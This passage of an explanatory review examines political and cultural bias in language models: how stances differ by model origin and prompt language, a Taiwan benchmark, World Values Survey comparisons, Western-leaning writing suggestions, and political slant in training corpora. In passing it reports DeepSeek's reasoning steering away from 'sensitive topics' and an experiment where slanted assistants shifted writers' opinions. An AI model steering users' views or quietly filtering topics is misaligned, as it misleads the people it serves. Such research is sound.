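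Comparing the regions shows a similar pattern. Models from Western companies gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and relatively low ratings to people associated with nationalisation and Marxism. Models from Arabic countries gave lower ratings than the others to people associated with human rights, equality and peace. The Russian models gave higher ratings to supporters of nationalisation and Marxism and, somewhat contradictorily, to both supporters and critics of the United States. The Chinese models gave especially low ratings to critics of China. These differences are relative, as most descriptions from every region were positive.

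The regional contrasts are also harder to interpret because the models answered in different sets of languages. The Arabic models answered only in Arabic and English and the Russian ones only in Russian and English, while the Western models also answered in French and Spanish. The Western average therefore includes more of the languages in which any model gives more progressive answers. The Arabic group shows the largest difference in the study, but it consists of two small models, with 30 billion and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with an estimated 200 billion for GPT-4o. Some of the apparent regional worldview may be due to the models' small size.

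The language a model answers in is easy to confuse with the country it comes from. In the preprint that Buyl and colleagues posted before journal publication, answers written in Arabic often favoured free-market figures, and American and French models wrote many of those answers. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, instead reports this preference for models from Arabic-speaking countries.

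The researchers also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, the two combinations most likely to matter in practice. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models mostly gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison fairly reflects what readers in the two countries might see, but it combines the effects of language and model origin. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up because so many people use the models.

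### Rivals from the same country

Buyl and colleagues also compared models from different companies within the United States, using only English answers, and within China, using only Chinese answers. Language can't explain the differences between models from the same country, and national law can't explain them by itself.

Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Dolan takes this as a sign that corporate culture, as well as national culture, shapes models. The results for other American companies make this less convincing. Meta's models resembled Gemini, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's resembled Grok, and few people would have predicted Claude's resemblance to Grok from the companies' reputations alone.

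Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen described people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more favourably, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan gave more favourable descriptions of people associated with economic strategy and central planning. Wenxiaoyan also leaned more towards China and Russia, and Qwen more towards the United States and Europe. The researchers suggest these differences arise because Baidu builds mainly for Chinese customers, while Alibaba wants to beat Western models on international leaderboards. This is plausible, but the study has no evidence about either company's plans. It does show that two large companies under the same government can produce noticeably different models.

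### Sixty topics in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger gave two American and two Chinese models the same tasks in English and Chinese to separate the effect of language from that of a model's origin. They found their topics by grouping 13,374 news articles. The 30 topics about China, such as the treatment of Uyghurs, came from American outlets including CNN and Fox News. The 30 about the United States, such as gun violence, came from Chinese outlets including Xinhua. Each list therefore reflects what a rival country's journalists find worth reporting.

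They then put each topic into 100 writing tasks, such as a letter to a boss, the plot of a novel or the outline of a report. With three framings and two languages, each model received 36,000 prompts. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the replies by stance because it matched human labels on a sample of 500 better than five other candidates did.

The table adds up their results. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of texts that mostly or only supported the topic, and the second is the percentage that mostly or only criticised it. The rest were neutral or refusals.

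| Model | China topics, in English | China topics, in Chinese | US topics, in English | US topics, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1 / 34.1 | 38.0 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 19.2 | 16.6 / 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8 / 27.1 | 39.0 / 10.8 | 13.2 / 19.0 | 14.3 / 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 / 33.4 | 31.3 / 17.9 | 22.1 / 10.5 | 27.1 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | 11.9 / 39.7 | 22.0 / 32.6 | 20.9 / 17.8 | 24.3 / 16.3 |

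In English, DeepSeek criticised China about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. Someone who tested them only in English might conclude that DeepSeek's origin hardly mattered.

All four models, including the two American ones, became more favourable to China when writing in Chinese. The share of texts containing only support rose from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek and from 6.0% to 22.1% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's Chinese texts about China were closer to DeepSeek's than to those of Llama, the other American model, which stayed much more critical. With only two models per country, an average for "American models" can hide a difference this large.

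On American topics, the Chinese models became much more critical when they wrote in Chinese, while the American models became slightly more supportive. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States, but on these totals, Chinese prompts disfavoured the United States only in the Chinese models.

GPT-4o-mini's Chinese texts supported the "American" topics more than its English texts did, but supporting one of these topics doesn't always mean supporting America. The three topics with the largest gaps between the two languages were the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, the role of China's giant pandas in diplomacy, and the return of a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. Some of the extra support in the Chinese texts may therefore be for panda diplomacy or the summit rather than for the United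 States.

### How large is the difference?

Lim and Röttger measure the gap between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two sets have the same mix of stances and grows as the mixes move apart. The calculation compares each set with the midpoint between them. If p is a stance's share in one set, q its share in the other and m the average of the two, the divergence is

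½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

where Σ means adding up over all the stances. DeepSeek's texts about China make a good example.

| Stance | English (p) | Chinese (q) | Midpoint (m) | p ln(p/m) | q ln(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.161 | 0.380 | 0.2705 | −0.0835 | 0.1292 |
| Neutral | 0.494 | 0.434 | 0.4640 | 0.0310 | −0.0290 |
| Against | 0.341 | 0.148 | 0.2445 | 0.1134 | −0.0743 |
| Refused | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.0210 | −0.0072 | 0.0210 |

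The last two columns add up to about 0.054 and 0.047, and the average of these totals is about 0.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, for two sets of answers with no stance in common. A value of 0.05 can look small next to that maximum, even though the share of supportive texts more than doubled. The same calculation for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both writing about China in English, gives 0.004. On this measure, changing DeepSeek's language made about 13 times as much difference as changing from DeepSeek to GPT-4o-mini in English.

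The divergence measures the size of the difference between the English and Chinese results, but not its direction. It would still be 0.05 if the two columns were swapped and DeepSeek described China more favorably in English, so the shares are always needed as well.

Lim and Röttger calculated the divergence for each topic separately and averaged the results. Changing the prompt language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing the model's origin produced 0.0559. The difference is statistically significant but small. These averages are not directly comparable with the 0.05 for DeepSeek, which comes from adding up all the topics first and so lets opposite shifts cancel out.

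Whether the language of the text or the model's country of origin matters more depends on the subject. Language mattered more for Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's handling of Covid-19 and its push for self-reliance in technology. GPT-4o-mini's texts on Xi's governance were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese. Origin mattered more for American influence in Latin America, American economic policy and the American response to natural disasters.

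Chinese and American models also differed widely on some topics, including the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and Chinese cyber-espionage. So although DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini match closely in English on China topics as a whole, they may well differ on the few that people worry about most.

### Ten questions about Taiwan

Ko's Taiwan benchmark seems to contradict these results, because DeepSeek Chat's English answers were closer to Beijing's position than its Chinese answers. Ko reports this as a pattern among Chinese models. Whether this pattern supports the suggestion of foreign propaganda depends on the questions, the scoring and the choice of Chinese script.

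Four of the ten questions ask for basic facts: who the president is, what the capital is, when the National Day falls and who governs Taiwan. Four more address the dispute directly, asking whether Taiwan is a country, which country it belongs to, what its political status is and how it relates to China. One asks about the independence movement, and the last is a request to "introduce Taiwan as a country", which presupposes that it is one.

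Ko requires the reply to every question to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and avoid Beijing's phrases. Evasive replies also fail, but if a reply uses a phrase such as "One Country Two Systems", a person reviews it before it is judged.

If the benchmark's criteria are applied literally, the reply "Taipei" would fail the question about the capital, because it is correct but doesn't acknowledge anyone's sovereignty. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model affirms Taiwan's sovereignty rather than whether it avoids repeating Beijing's position, so even a factual encyclopedia article could score badly.

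Replies that both score zero can still differ in ways readers would notice. Qwen3 Max described Taiwan as "a provincial-level administrative region of the People's Republic of China", stating Beijing's claim as settled fact. When Western models failed in Chinese, they more often attributed the claim to one side, with wording such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China".

The pattern is weaker than Ko suggests. All six Chinese models failed the benchmark, but only three of them did worse in English, two of those by a single question. MiniMax M2 did slightly better in English, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, meaning different total scores or different results on individual questions. In the published scores, only 12 did, since five models had identical results in both languages.

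Ko argues that if training text were responsible, Chinese models should do worse in Chinese than in English, because mainland sources dominate the Chinese-language web. A worse score in English would then need another cause, such as deliberate tuning. But all the Chinese prompts used Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, while the mainland uses Simplified ones. Text in Traditional characters is more likely to come from Taiwan, so a model could easily have learned to continue it from a more Taiwanese perspective. Ko lists this as a limitation and predicts that Simplified prompts would bring out more of Beijing's view. The choice of script could therefore explain why DeepSeek scored better in Chinese, without any plan to spread propaganda.

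Lim and Röttger used Simplified characters and found DeepSeek much friendlier to China in Chinese than in English. Their tasks differed from those in the CEIAS experiment, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the script, but they had far more evidence and it agrees with the CEIAS result. Asking Ko's questions many times in both scripts would be cheap and would probably show whether the script matters. Independent scorers would also help, because Ko scored the replies, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as a research assistant while also testing it.

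### Ratings of six leaders

Another way to look for national favouritism is to ask models to rate politicians. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2025) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini, Grok and the French company Mistral's model this way. Each model repeatedly rated six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the domestic economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

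Overall, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping positively, while the other three rated him negatively. DeepSeek also rated Putin higher than the Western models did. But it rated Macron above Xi and scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights.

These results only weakly support the idea that models favour their home countries. Mistral rated Macron no more favourably than the other models did. GPT-4o-mini and Grok rated Trump unfavourably, although he was president when the study appeared. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly, which was at odds with what Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was saying about him at the time. Only DeepSeek showed something like home favouritism, and only in comparison with other companies' models.

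Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may rate Macron highly because of friendly coverage of his visit to China in 2023. That explanation seems unnecessary, since every other model also rated him favorably. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek was trained on much of the same English text as the other models, and that something else then raised its rating of Xi. These ratings are also forced choices, like answers on the Political Compass, so the biographies in Buyl and colleagues' study are better evidence of what users read.

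DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English, and it rated Xi especially high in Simplified Chinese. This fits the idea that the script affected Ko's results.

The researchers then tested whether a model's opinion of a leader affects which false claims it accepts, using some claims that glorified a leader and some that attacked one. GPT and DeepSeek agreed more often with false praise of leaders they viewed more favourably. GPT agreed with attacks much less often, and DeepSeek's answers about attacks on Xi and Macron were censored. A likely reason is that companies train models to avoid insulting people but not to question praise. If so, a government that wants to use chatbots for propaganda would do better to praise its own leader than to attack another country's.

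DeepSeek also writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Chang and colleagues asked it to rate Xi, this reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, though the final answers didn't bring them up. Ko found a more explicit case in DeepSeek R1, which wrote that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", meaning Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China. A model is unlikely to have learned to write this from ordinary websites, so the reasoning is better evidence of deliberate training than the difference between Ko's English and Chinese scores. It doesn't show who wanted the model to behave this way, or whether they had foreign readers in mind.

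## Cultural values and style in everyday writing

Most people who write with a chatbot want help with ordinary writing, such as a wedding speech or an email to a manager, rather than an opinion. The model's cultural defaults still affect what it writes, including how formally it addresses the manager. Some researchers study these defaults through surveys about family, religion and morals. Others look at the writing itself, which is closer to what users see but harder to compare across countries.

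### Measuring the distance from a country

Researchers usually compare models' values with answers to the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about topics such as God, raising children and whether divorce is ever justifiable. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the survey to four models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. For questions with ordered options, they measured the distance between a model and the respondents as the average number of steps between the model's answer and each respondent's, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

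For example, suppose that a model calls religion "not very important" in life. The table gives invented survey results for two countries.

| Answer | Steps from the model's answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 2 | 60% | 10% |
| Rather important | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Not very important | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| Not at all important | 1 | 5% | 30% |

In country A, the average difference is (0.60 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.05 × 1) = 1.5 steps. The largest possible difference is three steps, so we divide by three to get a distance of 0.5. The same calculation for country B gives 0.7 steps and a distance of 0.23, so the model is closer to country B on this question. Averaging the distances over all the questions gives an overall distance for each country.

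If the model had answered "very important", its distance from country A would still have been 0.2, because 40% of people there chose another answer. A single answer can't match the range of answers in a country where people disagree, so a model may look closer to one country than to another partly because people in the first country agree with each other more.

Other researchers use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten of the survey's questions into two scores. The questions cover subjects such as happiness, trust in other people, national pride, signing petitions, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. One score runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The researchers then measure the straight-line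 distance between a model and a country on the map. If the two are 0.3 apart on one score and 0.4 on the other, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

A model's position on this map is less exact than it looks. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed ten models on a version of the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese companies, fell in the self-expression half. But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries. On their coordinates, OpenAI's GPT-4o is 0.8 units from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 3.1 units from its own smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. The models' shared lean toward self-expression is therefore much more trustworthy than a claim that a particular model is culturally Dutch or Canadian.

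### From GPT in 2023 to current models

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a test from World Values Survey and Pew questions and found that a model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and similar countries. Asking the model how someone from another country would respond did not remove this skew, and sometimes led it to justify its answer with stereotypes.

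Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared the survey answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries, using 262 variables. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question, about as many as the survey collects in a country. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers resembled a country's less as that distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70.

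Both studies tested American models, so they could not show whether a Chinese model would resemble Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable and a questionnaire on moral priorities such as loyalty, purity and care for others. It then measured how closely each model's pattern of high and low ratings matched that of individual Chinese and American respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

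All 20 models answered World Values Survey questions more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. Average similarity to the models was about 0.30 higher for the Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and hitting children and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. A Chinese company's model can therefore repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan while giving answers about sex and hitting children that are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents.

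Two other studies suggest the same for DeepSeek. Both measure the distance between a model and a country by adding up their differences on six cultural dimensions. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) puts DeepSeek V3.1 at 52 points from the United States, closer than GPT-5 at 87. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) puts both models at about 76. The older DeepSeek-V3 is farther from the United States than GPT-5 in the first study, at 97 points, but closer in the second, at 68.5. The first study also found that Meta's Llama 3.1 was close to Iran, so a model's closeness to a country does not reliably show who trained it.

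*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It used statements from debates instead of survey questions and reports that two Chinese models, taken together, closely reflected Chinese values, while two American models reflected American ones. But DeepSeek, one of the Chinese models, was the most indulgent model in the study, contrary to what China's published scores would predict. Twenty models answering two surveys are stronger evidence than four models, although debate statements may bring out differences that the surveys miss.

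*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a map of 40 countries. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's latest position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always gave the world's average answer would have been closer. Naming the country in the prompt cut the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Current models can therefore reproduce other countries' answers far better than their default answers suggest.

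### The same model in Chinese and English

In everyday use, the language of the prompt is often the only hint about where a user comes from. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether the prompt's language changes a model's answers on two ideas from cultural psychology. The first is whether people see themselves mainly as independent individuals or as members of a group. The second is whether they think analytically, by sorting things into categories, or holistically, by looking at how things relate. In a test of the second idea that Atari and colleagues had used, an analytic thinker given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" pairs hair with beard because both are kinds of hair, while a holistic thinker pairs hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair.

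Lu and colleagues found that GPT's responses were more group-minded and holistic in Chinese than in English. MIT Sloan, where Lu works, describes a similar difference in Baidu's ERNIE. These differences match those psychologists usually report between Chinese and American people.

In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) dispute how stable these tendencies are. Other results suggest that a model's answers can change with the language without becoming much closer to those of the people who speak it. Wedgwood and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages without naming a country. The answers differed from the models' English answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For three of the four models, they were slightly farther than the English answers from those of people interviewed in that language, while Gemini's were only 0.012 closer. The study's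 21,008 answers work out to one per question in each condition, so some of the difference may be random.

Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese prompts brought answers slightly closer to those of Chinese respondents, but all the models still resembled Americans more. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data. The judgements varied by language but were closest to the data from Western countries.

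Lu and colleagues may well be right that GPT becomes more group-minded in Chinese, but its answers to a user in Wuhan may still not resemble the views of people there. The effect of language seems weaker here than in Lim and Röttger's political writing tasks, where switching to Chinese more than doubled DeepSeek's share of texts supporting China.

### Western defaults in Arabic, and local models

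Models' cultural defaults are easier to see in Arabic, because a foreign drink or name stands out in a sentence about daily life. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2024) compared Arab and Western items, such as names and drinks, in the same Arabic text. Models tended towards the Western items, including models trained only on Arabic. Completing a sentence about the hours after prayer with a beer may be perfect Arabic, but it wouldn't suit most people who would write such a sentence.

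Results so far are poor for newer models built for a particular region. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers, on the cultural map because it refused to answer the question about national pride. When they used the midpoint of the scale in place of the missing answer, AceGPT landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They do not treat this as a real position. They also asked every question in English, even though the model was built for Arabic speakers.

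Wedgwood and colleagues asked models, in each region's own language, to predict how someone from a given country would answer. They then measured how much closer these predictions were to the survey results than the same model's ordinary English answers. For Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the four general models improved by 0.036 to 0.121, while the Arabic model Jais-2 got worse by 0.022. The Hindi model Airavata improved by 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but well behind GPT-5.4 at 0.093 and Gemini at 0.108.

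These figures measure improvement from each model's starting point, so a local model that already answered like local people would have had less room to improve. Both local models are also much smaller than the models they were compared with. The comparison shows that a regional label doesn't guarantee regional knowledge, but it doesn't show which model has the more suitable defaults.

### What a national average leaves out

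All these survey comparisons treat a country as if it had one set of values. But in Haslett and colleagues' data from the moral priorities questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. This makes "Chinese values" harder to define, and it means that resembling Americans is not always a sign of being foreign to China. The researchers checked whether this could explain their result, but all 20 models leaned towards American respondents far more than the Chinese average did.

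Values also change. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, only four of the 40 countries had barely moved on the map over roughly two decades. Even when the country was named, the models' answers best matched surveys that were, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. A model's picture of a country may therefore be outdated as well as foreign.

Another objection is that surveys record only what people say they value. The World Values Survey mostly interviews people face to face at home, where some will give the respectable answer about religion or divorce. A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to what it writes, as with the political quizzes. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to address this by turning the map's questions into scenarios and looking at which response the model favours. That is an improvement,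 but the model is still choosing a response rather than writing a text such as a wedding speech.

The most serious problem arises when a developer tries to make a model match the survey. Chinese respondents rated homosexuality as less justifiable than Americans did, so a model that matched the Chinese average would be more disapproving. A gay man in Chengdu who wants help writing to his parents would be worse off with that model, even though it would score better on "cultural alignment". In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia checked five models' answers both for closeness to Western values and for conflict with human rights principles. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a closer match to a survey is not a moral ideal. Surveys are still useful for finding out whose assumptions a model makes.

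### Writing about Diwali with GPT-4o

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined what people wrote instead of using surveys of values. For the study, which appeared at the CHI conference in 2025, they recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in their own country all their life. They found the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

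Each person wrote four English texts of at least 50 words. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure and one about a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The others wrote without help.

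The suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%). The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The paper still concludes that Americans benefited more, because they gained more speed for each suggestion they accepted. This argument seems weak because Indians accepted more of the suggestions (25%, against 19% for Americans), so dividing by the number accepted makes their gain look smaller.

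To see whether the writing itself changed, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

That increase could have come from either group, or from both copying the same assistant. The researchers therefore compared each group's writing with suggestions to the other group's writing without them. Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts were small. The Indian shift may have been larger partly because Indians used the tool more, with suggestions supplying 53% of the characters in their texts and 42% in the Americans'.

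A program trained to guess each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, when always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The emails don't mention festivals or food, so the suggestions must have changed style as well as subject. But the most common suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are standard office English everywhere, so the Indian emails may have become blander rather than more American.

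Texts about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, illustrate how cultural detail can disappear when people write with suggestions. One person writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another person, writing with suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but left out worship and called the day "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Much of the second text could describe Christmas with a few words changed. Different people wrote the two texts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

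GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. None of the Indian participants who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, but three of those with suggestions did. Of those without suggestions, 54% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with them. In groups this size, both differences are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

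The suggestions adapted once a writer had typed something recognisably Indian, so the default mattered most at the start of a text. Putting Diwali first for everyone in India would not fully solve the problem, because three of the 24 Indians writing without help chose Christmas, and India has tens of millions of Christians.

### Whether slanted help changes the writer's mind

Someone may accept a writing suggestion to save time without changing their mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether an assistant's suggestions affect writers' views as well as their text. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey about social media,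 and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterward. The survey finding matters more because the assistant wasn't suggesting words while people answered. But people took the survey straight after writing, so the change may not have lasted. The researchers had also deliberately slanted the assistant on one question, which is a much stronger influence than an ordinary chatbot's tendency to mention certain foods, such as pizza.

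*Reactive Writers* (2026) uses records of 1,291 writing sessions to examine how such influence might work. The positive assistant often brought up how social media connects people around the world, while the critical one brought up addiction, bullying and loneliness. The same topics then became more common in what people wrote, although the match was imperfect. This suggests that an assistant can influence a text by raising a subject first, without having to persuade the writer through argument. GPT-4o's habit of suggesting Christmas first could work in the same way, though people are probably surer of their favourite festival than of their opinion of social media.

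## What enters through the training text

GPT-4o may suggest Christmas before Diwali simply because its training text contains more about Christmas. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so outsiders can't check this, but they can study open collections of text (corpora) and the smaller models trained on them.

### Which pages a developer keeps

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. By February 2024 it held text from more than 250 billion pages, according to *State media control influences large language models*. They then choose which languages to keep. CulturaX, an open corpus that draws on Common Crawl, covers 167 languages and includes about 190 million Chinese documents.

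Dolma 3, the training corpus for the American open model OLMo 3, is almost entirely English. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled 500,000 of its documents, leaving out code and mathematics. A language detector confidently labeled 473,837 of them as English, which implies that about 95% of the ordinary text is English.

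Much of the web is spam or broken text, so many developers run a quality filter, a program that scores each page and discards the low scorers. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 gave higher scores to pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tests a copy of this filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. A model trained on text filtered this way would learn less from poor and rural teenagers, although nobody set out to exclude them. But these characteristics explained only a small part of the variation in scores, and the pattern may not hold for other kinds of writing, such as social media posts.

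A high score also doesn't mean that a page is accurate. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the filter's measure of quality doesn't match standards such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize. A similar filter for Chinese text would probably give high scores to state newspapers, because their articles are well edited and look like news. Some developers don't use such filters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists the corpora RefinedWeb and the original Dolma as examples, and describes the benefit of filtering as an open question.

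Developers also remove text that they consider harmful, such as hate speech. Nobody can read billions of pages, so they use another program to find it, and that program may have a slant of its own. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that political leanings in language models carried over into hate speech and misinformation detectors built on them. A developer who cleans a corpus with such a detector could pass its slant on to the next model. Even a perfect detector would change the political mix of the corpus. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, partly because giving every opinion equal space could mean including defenses of Nazism.

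### From partisan text to partisan models

Feng and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on whether training on partisan text makes a model partisan. They further pre-trained language models on partisan news and social media, and measured the models' political leanings on an economic and a social scale. They found that models pick up political leanings that reinforce the polarisation in their training text. They shared their news corpora but withheld the partisan models for ethical reasons.

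The experiment tested the effect of training a model on concentrated partisan text. An ordinary corpus mixes political text with recipes, product reviews and much else, and nobody had measured its overall political balance until Ceron and colleagues did so for three open models whose corpora don't overlap. They had two language models label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

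| Corpus | Model trained on it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Over 90% of each corpus is neutral, so even a small rate of labelling errors could account for many of the documents labelled political. In a test on American news articles, the labelling models wrongly gave 14% of the neutral ones a political leaning, though they probably make fewer mistakes on text such as recipes. The models also missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, which would make the true imbalance larger than the measured one. A separate count, based only on the known leanings of news outlets, found the same imbalance in Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb, so its direction is probably right.

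The researchers then compared the corpora with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they calculated a corpus's stance as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents supporting a position and O is the number opposing it. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice sites, asking for each answer 2,160 times with different wordings and repeated samples. The correlation between a corpus's stances and its model's stances averaged 0.88, although for Pythia it was only 0.66 and not statistically significant.

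This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the corpora also had very similar stances to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo 3's answers would therefore almost certainly also resemble the stances in RefinedWeb, which it didn't train on. The result fits the idea that models learn their politics from their training text, but it can't show that each model learned from its own. Ceron and colleagues also warn that the correlation doesn't prove that changing the text would change the model.

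If the idea is right, it would help explain why models from Chinese and Western companies had the same left lean on the Swiss questionnaire. Companies that take most of their text from the same web would get a similar political mix without sharing any political aims. Ordinary filtering might not change that mix much, because the more heavily curated corpora differed in how strongly they favoured some positions but leaned the same way overall.

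OLMo 3 already leaned in this direction as a base model, whereas the preference for China that Bladon and Bent measured in Qwen arose mostly after pre-training. A model's views on welfare may therefore come from a different source than its views on Chinese foreign policy.

### State news in an open corpus

A developer can also collect a government's messages without looking for them. *State media control influences large language models* (Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how this happens, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries.

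Waight and colleagues used two collections of state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX that shared many five-word sequences with these articles, scored the overlap from 0 to 1, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

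About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Documents about plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee, had the highest rate, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

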